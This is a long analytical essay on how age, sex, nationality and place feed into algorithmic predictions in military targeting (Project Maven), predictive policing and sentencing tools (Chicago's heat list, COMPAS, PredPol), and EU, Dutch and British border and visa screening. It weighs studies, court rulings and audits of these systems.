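Project Maven, an American military programme, began with a simpler task than Lavender's. Its computer-vision models detect people and vehicles in drone footage. An analyst can often check a detection by looking at the image, but the image may not show whether the people in a vehicle are fighters.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept, describes a strike in October 2019, when American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he was in the vehicle, on his way home from work at an olive press. He lost his right arm, and his two friends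 died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, the detection was correct and the inference about the passengers was wrong. The published account does not give the basis for the commander's inference. The vehicle was about 300 metres from the raid, so its location may have served as a proxy for hostile intent.

Better detection can increase the harm done by a bad rule about status. Suppose 100 vehicles pass near a raid, 10 of them carrying fighters, and a commander attacks every vehicle his staff notice. If human observers notice half of the civilian vehicles, he hits 45 of them. If software detects 90 per cent, he hits 81. Better detection could also protect civilians, for example by showing a commander, before he fires, that there are people beside the target.

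Early versions of Maven were often poor even at detecting objects. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reports accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 per cent. These figures are not specific to Somalia, and they measure how well the models found objects, not how often anyone mistook a civilian for a fighter.

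### Before and after Maven in Somalia

According to Manson, the US military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes there in the two years before and after.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

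The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate, 0.52 per strike. The share of strikes with civilian casualties also rose, but the earlier period had only about 9 such strikes, so chance alone could explain the difference.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but he does not claim that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside the government can compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not. Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster. Palantir, which supplies the software, told Airwars and The Intercept that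 its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

Looser rules for strikes are also a strong rival explanation. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, though the White House would not confirm or deny the change. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any new software.

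The casualty counts are also in dispute. For the whole American campaign in Somalia since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates between 91 and 167 civilian deaths, while US forces have confirmed 5. Airwars relies largely on local reports, so changes in how fully people report deaths could affect comparisons over time.

The rule changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old rule and the new one. Comparing only those nine months with the two years after December 2017 would at least keep that rule the same, but it would leave few strikes to compare.

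## Age, sex and place in predictions of crime

American courts and police forces disclose more about their software than the Pentagon does about Maven, so outsiders can examine how age, sex and place affect the software's predictions. Person-based systems score named individuals to predict who will be involved in crime. Place-based systems predict where crime will happen and mark small areas on a map for officers to patrol. A place-based system may hold no data about anyone's age or sex.

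Person-based and place-based systems can both count against a young man who has done nothing. A person-based system may add points for youth, and if it scores only people whom police have arrested, most of them will be men. A place-based system leaves the choice of person to the officer. Suppose a marked area has one burglary every 20 shifts, and 200 people pass through it on each shift. The chance that a given passer-by is about to commit a burglary is 1 in 4,000. If every burglar is a young man, and 40 of the 200 are young men, the chance for each of them is still 1 in 800. An officer who knows that the area is "high risk" may stop them anyway, and an audit of the software would not show that age or sex played any part.

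### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In late 2013, a Chicago police commander made an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old black man, and warned him not to commit any further crimes. According to *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was one of about 400 people on the city's "heat list", officially the Strategic Subject List.

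The first version of the list ranked people by their links to homicide victims and did not use age. It counted how often police had arrested each person with someone who was later killed, or with someone who had been arrested with such a victim. The 426 highest-ranked people went on the list in March 2013. According to slides from the National Academies, 3 of the 405 people killed in Chicago over the next year were on it. People on the list were therefore killed at nearly 50 times the average rate for the city's 2.7 million or so residents, though three deaths are too few for a precise estimate. Even so, less than 1 per cent of the people on the list were killed, and they made up less than 1 per cent of the city's victims.

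Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, examined whether the list reduced violence. They matched people on the list with similar people who were not, and compared how many in each group were shot, killed or arrested for a shooting. They also checked whether the city's homicide trend changed after the programme began. Being on the list made no difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, and they found no effect on citywide homicides. But listed people were 2.88 times as likely as their matches to be arrested for a shooting, a figure the BBC quoted in *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*.

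The researchers suggested that officers had used the list as a source of leads for closing shooting cases. Matching balances only characteristics recorded in the data, so listed people may also have differed in ways the researchers could not see. The city's police superintendent denied that the list was a tool for targeting arrests, according to Chicago magazine. In its reply, the Chicago Police Department (2016) pointed out that the study had tested the effect of using the predictions, not their accuracy. It added that it had moved to Version 5, which it called more than three times as accurate as the version in the study.

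Version 5 did use age. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists its eight inputs:

- times the person had been shot
- times the person had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violence
- arrests for weapons offences
- arrests for drugs
- gang affiliation
- the trend in the person's involvement in crime
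- age at latest arrest

The advisory does not give the weights, but it says that younger people had higher scores and that a wrong age could change a score significantly. Sex, race and address were not inputs. But the model scored everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor non-violent offence, and nobody else, so a gunshot victim with no arrests had no score.

The model predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting. A high score could therefore mean that a person was likely to be shot, and having been shot before was one of the inputs. Police used the score to offer people social services, but they also treated it as a proxy for being an offender when they used it to help pick "repeat offenders" for tougher prosecution. From March 2015 they mentioned it in arrest reports too.

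Many officers also misunderstood what a score meant. Police had confirmed 16.3 per cent of the people with Version 5 scores as gang members, but one district commander put the figure at about 95 per cent, and an intelligence officer believed it was all of them.

Another flaw in the age input was that it recorded age at last arrest, so a man last arrested at 19 remained 19 in the model until police arrested him again. The department should have dropped people after four years without an arrest, but the inspector general found that it kept their scores. It did not update any scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Arrests counted even if a court later acquitted the person, so if the list led police to make more arrests, those arrests could have raised later scores.

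By July 2018, nearly 400,000 people had a score. Neither the department nor RAND, the research organisation it hired as evaluator, evaluated Versions 2 to 5, so no public evidence supports the claim of a threefold gain in accuracy. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

READI Chicago, a later project in the same city, used both an algorithm and human referrals to find men and offer them an 18-month job, therapy and other support. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, by Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 participants. Over 20 months, the control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 people, so predictions can evidently find people in great danger. A false positive in a programme like this costs some money and gives a man a job he may have needed anyway, whereas a false positive on the heat list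 could lead to a police commander visiting him at home.

### How much of a violence score is age

COMPAS, a commercial risk score that courts in several American states use, draws on a 137-item questionnaire. The company that sells it has published the types of information the score uses but not their weights. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, estimated the role of age from 4,020 cases in Broward County, Florida, by measuring how much of the variation in the violence score each factor could account for.

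| Factors included | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Age | 57% |
| Current charge and criminal history | About 20% |
| Sex and race | 10% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| All of the above, including juvenile and prison records | 72% |

Age explained a further 48 per cent of the variation after accounting for every other factor, while no other factor added more than 5 per cent. Age mattered less in the COMPAS score for any new crime, where it explained 27 per cent on its own.

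Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, object that such estimates can mislead because COMPAS uses answers that outsiders do not have. If young people are more often unemployed, for example, some of the effect of unemployment will look like an effect of age. Stevenson and Slobogin acknowledge this but reply that young people get much higher scores either way. That is a fair answer to a young defendant who wants to know why his score is high, but it is less helpful to someone trying to fix the formula.

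Rudin and colleagues isolated age in another way, by looking for people with no criminal history before their current arrest. These people should have the lowest possible score for their age, so the bottom edge of a graph of scores against age should show what age alone contributes. That edge was steepest among the youngest defendants, although it should be a straight line according to the company's documentation. The violence score fell by about 0.2 points a year until nearly age 22, by 0.07 a year until the mid-thirties, and more slowly after that.

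On this estimate, the contribution of age to the score falls by about 0.8 points between 18 and 22, which is almost a full standard deviation (0.86), even if the defendant's record doesn't change. Rudin and colleagues had to assume that the missing questionnaire answers also took their lowest values for these people, which only the company could confirm.

They then tested a rule that uses only age and predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so the rule flagged more black people, including more who were not arrested again. The gap for COMPAS was larger. Age could therefore explain part of the racial difference in COMPAS's errors, but that difference still harms the people the score wrongly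 flags.

Tools with public formulas also commonly give age a heavy weight. In Virginia's sentencing tool for fraud and larceny, being 18 adds 21 points, while three or more adult felony convictions add 15. Some tools leave age out, including those Ohio and Indiana use for people under community supervision.

### Higher risk, less blame

American law often treats youth as a reason for leniency. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Supreme Court banned the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18, partly because adolescents are less culpable than adults. The traits that make them less culpable, such as impulsiveness and susceptibility to peers, also make them more likely to offend. A young man should therefore get a shorter sentence from a judge who wants to punish in proportion to blame, but he might get a longer one if the judge wants to prevent crime by locking up dangerous people.

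A judge can weigh these aims against each other only if they know how much of the score comes from age. Stevenson and Slobogin imagine James, an 18-year-old facing a marijuana charge, and Carl, a 40-year-old facing an assault charge who has an armed robbery conviction and has served two years in prison. Both could plausibly get the same violence score, though Carl's would come from what he did and James's mainly from his age. If the judge takes "high risk of violence" as a description of James's character, the judge will be treating his youth as a reason to blame him, which no theory of punishment supports.

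They propose telling the judge which three factors contributed most to each score. This would take little effort, and it would work even if the company kept its formula secret. But the judge still would not learn how quickly the risk will fall. If it drops as steeply in the early twenties as Rudin and colleagues' curve suggests, a long sentence for an 18-year-old will mostly cover years in which he would have been much less dangerous. The relationship between age and arrest can also change from one generation to the next.

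Age points have affected real sentences in Virginia. *Young and Dangerous*, a law review comment, cites a study that found that after the state adopted its tool, offenders under 23 became 4 per cent more likely than older ones to be incarcerated, and their sentences became 13 per cent longer. The increases would have been 15 and 60 per cent if judges had followed the tool fully, so the judges evidently made some allowance for youth.

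The conflict is weaker before trial. A judge deciding on release is not supposed to punish anyone, so reduced blame matters less to the decision. Tom Weller, the fictional defendant who scores an extra point for being 20, could still complain that the point isn't based on anything particular to him, but he couldn't complain that it contradicts the purpose of the hearing.

### Sex and *State v. Loomis*

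A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a COMPAS report. Loomis argued that using the report's risk score violated his right to due process because the score took his sex into account, its formula was secret, and it was based on data about groups rather than about him. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected all three arguments, though it warned judges not to let the score determine a sentence. The court reasoned that including sex made the score more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the trial judge relied on his sex.

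One argument for including sex in risk predictions is that it makes them more accurate. Suppose that among defendants with a certain record, 30 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women reoffend, and that 79 per cent of defendants are men, as in the Broward County data. A tool that ignores sex will give everyone with that record a risk of about 27 per cent, which is 3 percentage points too low for men and 12 too high for women. The error is larger for women because the average mainly reflects men. If the threshold for "high risk" is 25 per cent, the tool will classify all these women as high risk, whereas a tool that included sex would put their risk at 15 per cent.

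Leaving sex out of a score therefore disadvantages the group with the lower risk. But this does not fully answer Loomis's objection. If the score included sex, a man would still get a higher score than a woman with the same record because of what other men had done. A court could limit the harm by using sex only to lower women's scores, but equal records would still lead to unequal scores.

Sex seems to matter much less than age in COMPAS. Stevenson and Slobogin found that sex added at most 5 per cent to the explained variation after accounting for the other factors. Virginia's tool for non-violent offenders openly includes sex.

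### How patrols shape the data

PredPol, one of the best-known place-based systems, uses a method adapted from earthquake research. Each square on a city map has a background crime rate, and every recorded crime raises the predicted rate there for a while, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The software uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. According to The Markup (2021), the company claimed that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations that other systems had caused.

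Lum and Isaac tested the published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey and a simulated population to estimate where drug users lived. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely poor, non-white areas as elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on police records, it targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

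They then assumed that officers would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into the data. The algorithm's estimates increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen. Critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) replied that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that the feedback would occur even if the researchers' map of drug use was wrong.

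Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the mechanism with an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the patrol discovers a crime. Even if the districts have the same crime rate, the mix of balls will never reliably reflect this, because in the long run it depends on the starting records and on luck in the early draws. If a patrol finds crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent in B, every patrol will eventually go to B, though this could take a very long time.

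Their Oakland figures show how the error grows. The district with the most records begins with 609 balls and another busy district with 379, so the first gets 62 per cent of patrols. A patrol would find an average of 3.69 crimes a day in the first district and 2.82 in the second, so the first district's fair share of patrols, in proportion to crime, is 57 per cent. On the first day, the expected number of new records is 0.62 × 3.69, or about 2.3, in the first district and 0.38 × 2.82, or about 1.1, in the second. The first district therefore supplies 68 per cent of the new records, and its share of patrols rises the next day.

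The table continues this calculation using each day's average result. As in the simulation by Ensign and colleagues, each ball has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day, so old crimes gradually stop counting.

| Time | Share of patrols in the first district |
|---|---|
| Start | 62% |
| After 1 year | 76% |
| After 2 years | 89% |
| After 3 years | 95% |
| After 5 years | 99% |
| Fair share | 57% |

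Ensign and colleagues propose that if a district gets 62 per cent of patrols, the police should discard 62 per cent of the crimes that officers discover there before updating the model. In the example, this would make the first district's expected share of new records exactly 57 per cent. The correction assumes that patrols are equally good at finding crime everywhere, and it would fail if officers made more arrests in one district for the same conduct.

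### Victim reports and a field trial

PredPol's main reply was that it did not predict drug crime. The company told Mic for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it left out these offences because police can enforce drug laws selectively. It concentrated on crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report whether or not an officer is nearby.

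This weakens the feedback considerably. If victim reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight in the Oakland example, and both reflect true crime rates, the urn model settles at sending about 60 per cent of patrols to the first district instead of 57. Ensign and colleagues stress that victim reports alone do not remove the error, but this error is much smaller than sending all the patrols to one place. A worse problem, which HRDAG raises, would arise if residents of some districts trusted the police less and reported fewer crimes. No correction for patrols would solve that problem.

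*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides evidence from real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol. Officers received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side. A random draw decided whether an algorithm or a human analyst chose that day's boxes, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

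The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in each division did not rise on the algorithm's days, but officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on those days. The algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

The trial is good evidence that replacing an analyst's map with this algorithm did not change the ethnic mix of arrests. It cannot show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts' maps may have had the same bias. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest, where a young man in a marked box would be most likely to notice the difference. They warn that their results might not hold for a system that used data on arrests or discretionary offences.

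The simulation and the trial are compatible because they used different data. Lum and Isaac used drug records, which depend heavily on where officers go, while the Los Angeles police used mostly crimes that victims had reported. The choice of data seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

### Britain's homicide research and police tools

In April 2025, the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about research at the UK Ministry of Justice that officials had called the Homicide Prediction Project. The project examined whether more data could improve predictions of who would kill. According to Statewatch, it used records on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including their sex, ethnicity, age at first contact with the police, and signs of mental illness or self-harm. Statewatch said some of these people had no convictions, but the ministry replied that the project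 was for research only and used data on people with at least one conviction.

The low base rate of homicide limits how well any such model could predict it. If 200 of 500,000 people in the data will go on to kill someone, and a model flags half of them along with 1 per cent of everyone else, only about 2 per cent of the people it flags will go on to kill. Probation officers might reasonably use such a list to decide whom to see more often, but it could not justify detaining anyone.

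British police forces already use simpler systems. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) counted at least 33 forces that had used predictive tools. Of these, 32 had used them to predict where crime would happen and 11 to assess individuals. Amnesty called for a ban, arguing that the tools rely on records of biased policing and send officers back to the same communities. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces have limited resources and that the public expects them to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime. Both arguments are reasonable, but the count does not show how many of the tools rely on victim reports and how many on stops or arrests. In August 2025, the government announced plans for a crime-prediction map of England and Wales, to be fully working by 2030.

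### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has banned selling or using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based "solely" on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of residence and type of car as examples of characteristics that should not be the sole basis for such an assessment.

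An exception covers systems that support a human assessment of whether a person is involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. Police who have a witness and a fingerprint could use software to help evaluate a suspect, but not to pick the suspect out of the population by age, address and family background alone.

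The scope of the ban depends heavily on the word "solely". A tool that scored young men by age, sex and neighbourhood would clearly fall under it. The Strategic Subject List is harder to classify because it also used past arrests and injuries. Those are facts about a person's history but not evidence of involvement in any particular new crime, and using a computer to turn them into a score is still profiling. A police force might argue that an officer's independent review takes the decision outside the ban, but that argument would be weak if the officer simply accepted the score.

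The ban covers predictions about people, so a map of likely burglaries generally falls outside it, according to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025. A police force could therefore stop scoring young men by name and still send officers to the streets where they live. Tools outside the ban may still count as "high-risk" under the Act and so carry separate duties, including human oversight and checks on data quality.

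The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An army in the EU could use software like Lavender without breaching Article 5, though international humanitarian law would still apply. The exclusion would not cover a police force that used the same software to predict ordinary crime.

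## Nationality, age and sex in border and visa screening

Border agencies mostly try to predict breaches of immigration rules rather than crime. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) created the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), a permit that visitors who need no visa, such as Americans and Britons, will have to get before travelling to most of the EU. ETIAS is meant to detect an "illegal immigration risk", meaning that someone may not meet the conditions of entry and stay, and a "security risk", meaning a threat to public policy, internal security or international relations. The same screen is therefore used to find both terrorists and tourists who might overstay to work. Agencies have records of many overstayers but very few terrorists, so a screen's success in identifying overstayers is little guide to its success in identifying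 terrorists.

### Looking up a traveller and inferring a status

Screening can have up to three layers. In the first, software compares a traveller's name and passport number with watchlists and records of stolen documents. Somebody has already reached a conclusion about the listed person, and the software infers only whether the traveller is that person. The conclusion may rest on weak evidence, or the traveller may only share the listed person's name.

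The second layer uses rules built from traveller profiles. Officials describe a kind of traveller, such as men of a certain age and nationality who apply from a certain city, and the software flags everyone who fits. In the third layer, a model uses data on past travellers to learn how much weight to give each feature, then calculates a score. Both layers infer a person's status from what other people did. A traveller can challenge a watchlist match by proving that he is a different person, but he cannot challenge a profile that way because his age, nationality and city do match it.

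### ETIAS

ETIAS will use the first two layers. As openDemocracy explains, it will compare each application with existing EU, Europol and Interpol databases, with its own watchlist, and with a set of risk indicators. Only the indicators are used to infer anything about the applicant's intentions.

The regulation's chapter on *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist* describes how officials will build them. The European Commission first defines the risks, using statistics and reports from member states, and must review them at least every six months. In its act defining the risks, the European Commission says that this analysis should produce sets of characteristics of specific groups of travellers. A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, then writes indicators that combine data including one or more of the following:

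- age range, sex and nationality
- country and city of residence
- level of education
- job group

A hypothetical indicator might flag men aged 18 to 30 from one country who live in its capital and work in construction. If 6 per cent of these men had overstayed in the past, compared with 1 per cent of all visitors, the indicator would correctly identify a group with a higher overstay rate, but 94 per cent of the men it flagged would still go home on time.

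The regulation forbids indicators based solely on sex or age, but not those based solely on nationality. It also forbids any use of information that reveals race, ethnic or social origin, language or religion. This is hard to reconcile with the permitted list, because education and job reveal much about social origin, and nationality combined with city could identify an ethnic minority quite precisely. The ban's effect will depend on whether the unit checks its combinations of data for such links or merely leaves out the forbidden columns.

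Four of the six kinds of evidence that the Commission may use include past refusals of travel permits or of entry at the border. Unlike overstays, refusals are decisions made by officials. If an indicator makes officials more suspicious of a group and they refuse more of its members, the higher refusal rate becomes evidence for keeping the indicator.

An applicant who matches nothing gets a permit automatically. If an applicant does match something, the central unit checks that the match is genuine and passes the application to officials in a member state, who examine it by hand. The regulation bars them from refusing anyone automatically because of a risk indicator and requires an individual assessment. Refused applicants can appeal. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2021), asked for indicators that minimise the number of innocent people wrongly identified, but nobody can measure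 that number until the system runs.

Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed the launch of its ETIAS travel permit indefinitely. By mid-October the application portal had not opened and there was no new date, according to Corry (2026) in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*. Corry attributes the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the database that records foreigners' arrivals and departures. Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, considered a launch in 2026 unlikely.

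### Dutch visa profiles

The Netherlands has used similar profiles on people who do need a visa. Lighthouse Reports' *Ethnic Profiling*, an investigation with the newspaper NRC, found that the foreign ministry had profiled millions of applicants since 2015. Its examples of risk profiles include Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied from Paramaribo, and unmarried Nepalese men aged about 35 to 40 who wanted a tourist visa.

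*Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2023) describes the system the Dutch foreign ministry uses to screen visa applications. The software checks whether the ministry or other Dutch agencies hold information about the applicant, the host or the employer, such as a previous overstay or forged papers. It also checks whether the application fits a profile. It combines the results into a score, in which information about the people involved always outweighs a profile, and recommends a fast, regular or intensive track. An official then decides whether to grant the visa.

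A profile combines at least three of seven traits: nationality, sex, age group, marital status, occupation, purpose of travel and place of application. At least one trait must describe the person and at least one the application, so nationality, sex and age group form a valid profile only if a trait such as purpose of travel is added. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that the software generates about 1,100 profiles a month (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Podt (beiden D66)*, 2023). Most are "opportunity profiles", which speed up an application.

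The ministry hired SigmaRed, a Canadian company, to audit the system. SigmaRed's *Report on Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) gives the rules for creating a profile. For each group of past applications, the rules depend on the share that officials turned down (the refusal rate) and the share that matched other agencies' records (the hit rate).

| Profile | Hit rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
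| Opportunity | Below 0.25% | Below 5% |
| Opportunity | 0.25–0.5% | Below 2.5% |
| Risk | 1–5% | Above 16% |
| Risk | Above 5% | Any |

Past refusals therefore affect who gets extra scrutiny. Suppose two groups both have a hit rate of 2 per cent, but officials have refused 17 per cent of the first and 15 per cent of the second, and only the first becomes a risk profile. If closer examination then turns up a missing document in another 3 per cent of its files, its refusal rate rises to 20 per cent and it remains a risk profile. The second group may have just as many missing documents, but officials examine its files less closely. The loop can also favour a group, since an opportunity profile brings less scrutiny, which may keep refusals low.

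SigmaRed warned about this loop. The minister replied in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2024) that refusals on the intensive track had fallen from almost 56 per cent in 2017 to about 33 per cent. The ministry also says that closer attention can help applicants, because an official may ask for a missing document in an interview instead of refusing at once.

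The falling rate is good evidence against a feedback loop that keeps getting worse, but weaker evidence that the profiles are fair, because the rate would also fall if the ministry moved more harmless applicants onto the intensive track. According to Lighthouse Reports, officials refused 33 per cent of applications on the intensive track and 3.5 per cent on the low-risk track in March 2023. That gap doesn't prove bias, since the intensive track includes people with records of overstaying.

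The ministry tested whether the recommendation itself influences officials by giving 42 of them six fictional applications with varying track labels. According to the minister, the study, described in Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Bias experiment* (2024), found that the labels had no effect on decisions. But the study was small. If every official judged all six cases, each label had about 84 decisions, and a real difference of 15 percentage points in refusals could easily have gone undetected. Officials who know they are in an experiment may also be more careful than usual.

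### What the Dutch audits tested

The ministry's data protection officer advised it in March 2021 to stop profiling applicants immediately. The ministry asked outside lawyers and privacy consultants for further opinions. Terstegge and Hutter (2022), in *Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen*, agreed that nationality counted as sensitive data here, because the ministry could foresee that using it might lead to indirect distinctions by ethnicity. They still considered the profiling permissible, partly because it could reduce the subjective bias of individual officials. But they assumed that profiling worked, saying this was the ministry's area of expertise, and only lightly checked the ministry's claim that it needed to use nationality.

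SigmaRed analysed almost 2.5 million applications and found no disproportionate discrimination by age, sex or marital status after adjusting for historical data. It made this adjustment by comparing each group's presence in risk profiles with its refusal rate. If officials had refused a nationality too readily for years, its overrepresentation in risk profiles would therefore appear justified. The audit can detect profiles that are harsher than the officials' decisions, but not unfairness in the decisions themselves.

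Yemeni was the only nationality that failed, with about 3,000 applications. The minister called this explicable because 2.02 per cent of Yemeni cases involved an asylum claim after a short-stay visa, about 12 times the 0.17 per cent for other nationalities. But about 98 per cent of Yemeni cases involved no such claim, and claiming asylum is a legal procedure, so it is little evidence that the claimants were dangerous.

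The ministry had rejected an earlier study by the Rijks ICT Gilde, a government pool of technical specialists. It complained, among other things, that the researchers had examined the link between profiles and final decisions when it had asked only about the algorithm. SigmaRed found that this link persisted after accounting for age, sex, nationality and marital status, but could not tell whether the profiles influenced officials' decisions or whether profiles and decisions both reflected a factor missing from the data.

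In the ministry's defence, visa law already treats people differently by nationality, since some need a visa and others do not. The ministry also cites a ruling by the Hague appeal court. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, the court held that distinctions by nationality in a risk assessment are not discrimination if they are relevant to making the right visa decision. That is a reasonable argument for allowing nationality, but it depends on how well nationality predicts an applicant's conduct, which refusals measure poorly. The Dutch privacy regulator summoned the minister in 2023 to explain the system, according to DutchNews.nl's *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023). In February 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs* page still listed the system as in use.

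### Britain's streaming tool

In the 2024 answers to parliament, the Dutch minister defended the system partly by contrasting it with Britain's, which she said could use nationality on its own. From 2015, the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate each visa application green, amber or red, and officials examined red applications more closely than green ones. The Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities that automatically received a higher risk rating.

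The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. They argued that it discriminated by race and that its use of past refusals created a feedback loop. If officials refused many applicants from one country, its nationals received worse ratings, and officials who saw those ratings refused still more. This loop was potentially more direct than the Dutch one, because nationality alone was enough to cause it.

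The Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and that officials decided each on its merits. It also said that the tool complied with the Equality Act, which lets ministers authorise some distinctions by nationality in immigration decisions. In August 2020, before a court could rule, the department withdrew the tool without accepting the charity's allegations. It promised a redesign that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. The interim process left nationality out and relied on facts more specific to the applicant, such as previous travel.

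A clean travel history is better evidence about a particular applicant than nationality, but it depends on earlier visa decisions. Applicants with several visa refusals have had fewer chances to travel abroad and return on time.

### The EU court on passenger data

In June 2022, in the Belgian case *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), the EU Court of Justice upheld an EU directive on airline passenger data but interpreted it narrowly and set limits on profiling. The directive requires airlines to send booking data, such as itineraries and payment details, to a police unit in each member state. The unit compares the data with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria for spotting people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

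The court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It also reasoned that if nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, an official cannot properly review the match and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court.

The ruling clearly excludes a model that keeps adjusting itself. It is less clear about a model that engineers train once, approve and then freeze. The weights of such a model are fixed in advance, but a reviewer may understand them no better. In the Dutch visa system, to which the ruling does not directly apply, it is easy to explain why a group fits a risk profile, but the groups are not fixed in advance. People wrote the system's simple rules, and the ministry stresses that it is not self-learning. Yet every month new data, rather than officials,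 determine which nationalities, ages and occupations fall into a risk profile.

The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found at least five out of six automated matches to be wrong. The positive predictive value was therefore no more than about 17 per cent, and that counts every match that survived review as correct, although such a match only identifies someone worth investigating. The figure covers all the automated checks, so it does not show how the criteria performed compared with the database searches. The Court accepted these errors partly because people were reviewing the matches.

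Member states must therefore give reviewers clear, objective standards for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and for checking that the match is not discriminatory. Reviewers must keep records, and authorities must give the reviewers' conclusion priority over the software's. The criteria must also take account of facts in a passenger's favour. A 20-second check that a flagged person is male would not meet these requirements.

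### NSEERS, an explicit demographic rule

A year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States introduced the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System (NSEERS), which openly used nationality and sex as criteria. It covered selected visitors arriving at the border, and its "call-in" programme covered men already in the country. Under that programme, men aged 16 or over from 25 countries who were on temporary visas had to report to an immigration office, where officials photographed, fingerprinted and questioned them. All of the countries except North Korea were Arab or had large Muslim populations.

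By the end of September 2003, the government had registered 177,260 people, 83,519 of them through the call-in programme. It began deportation proceedings against 13,799 of the men called in, or about one in six, and detained 2,870. Officials said 11 registrants had suspected links to terrorism, but no publicly known terrorism conviction resulted from the programme. Even if all 11 had such links and were among the men called in, they would make up about one in 7,600 of those men.

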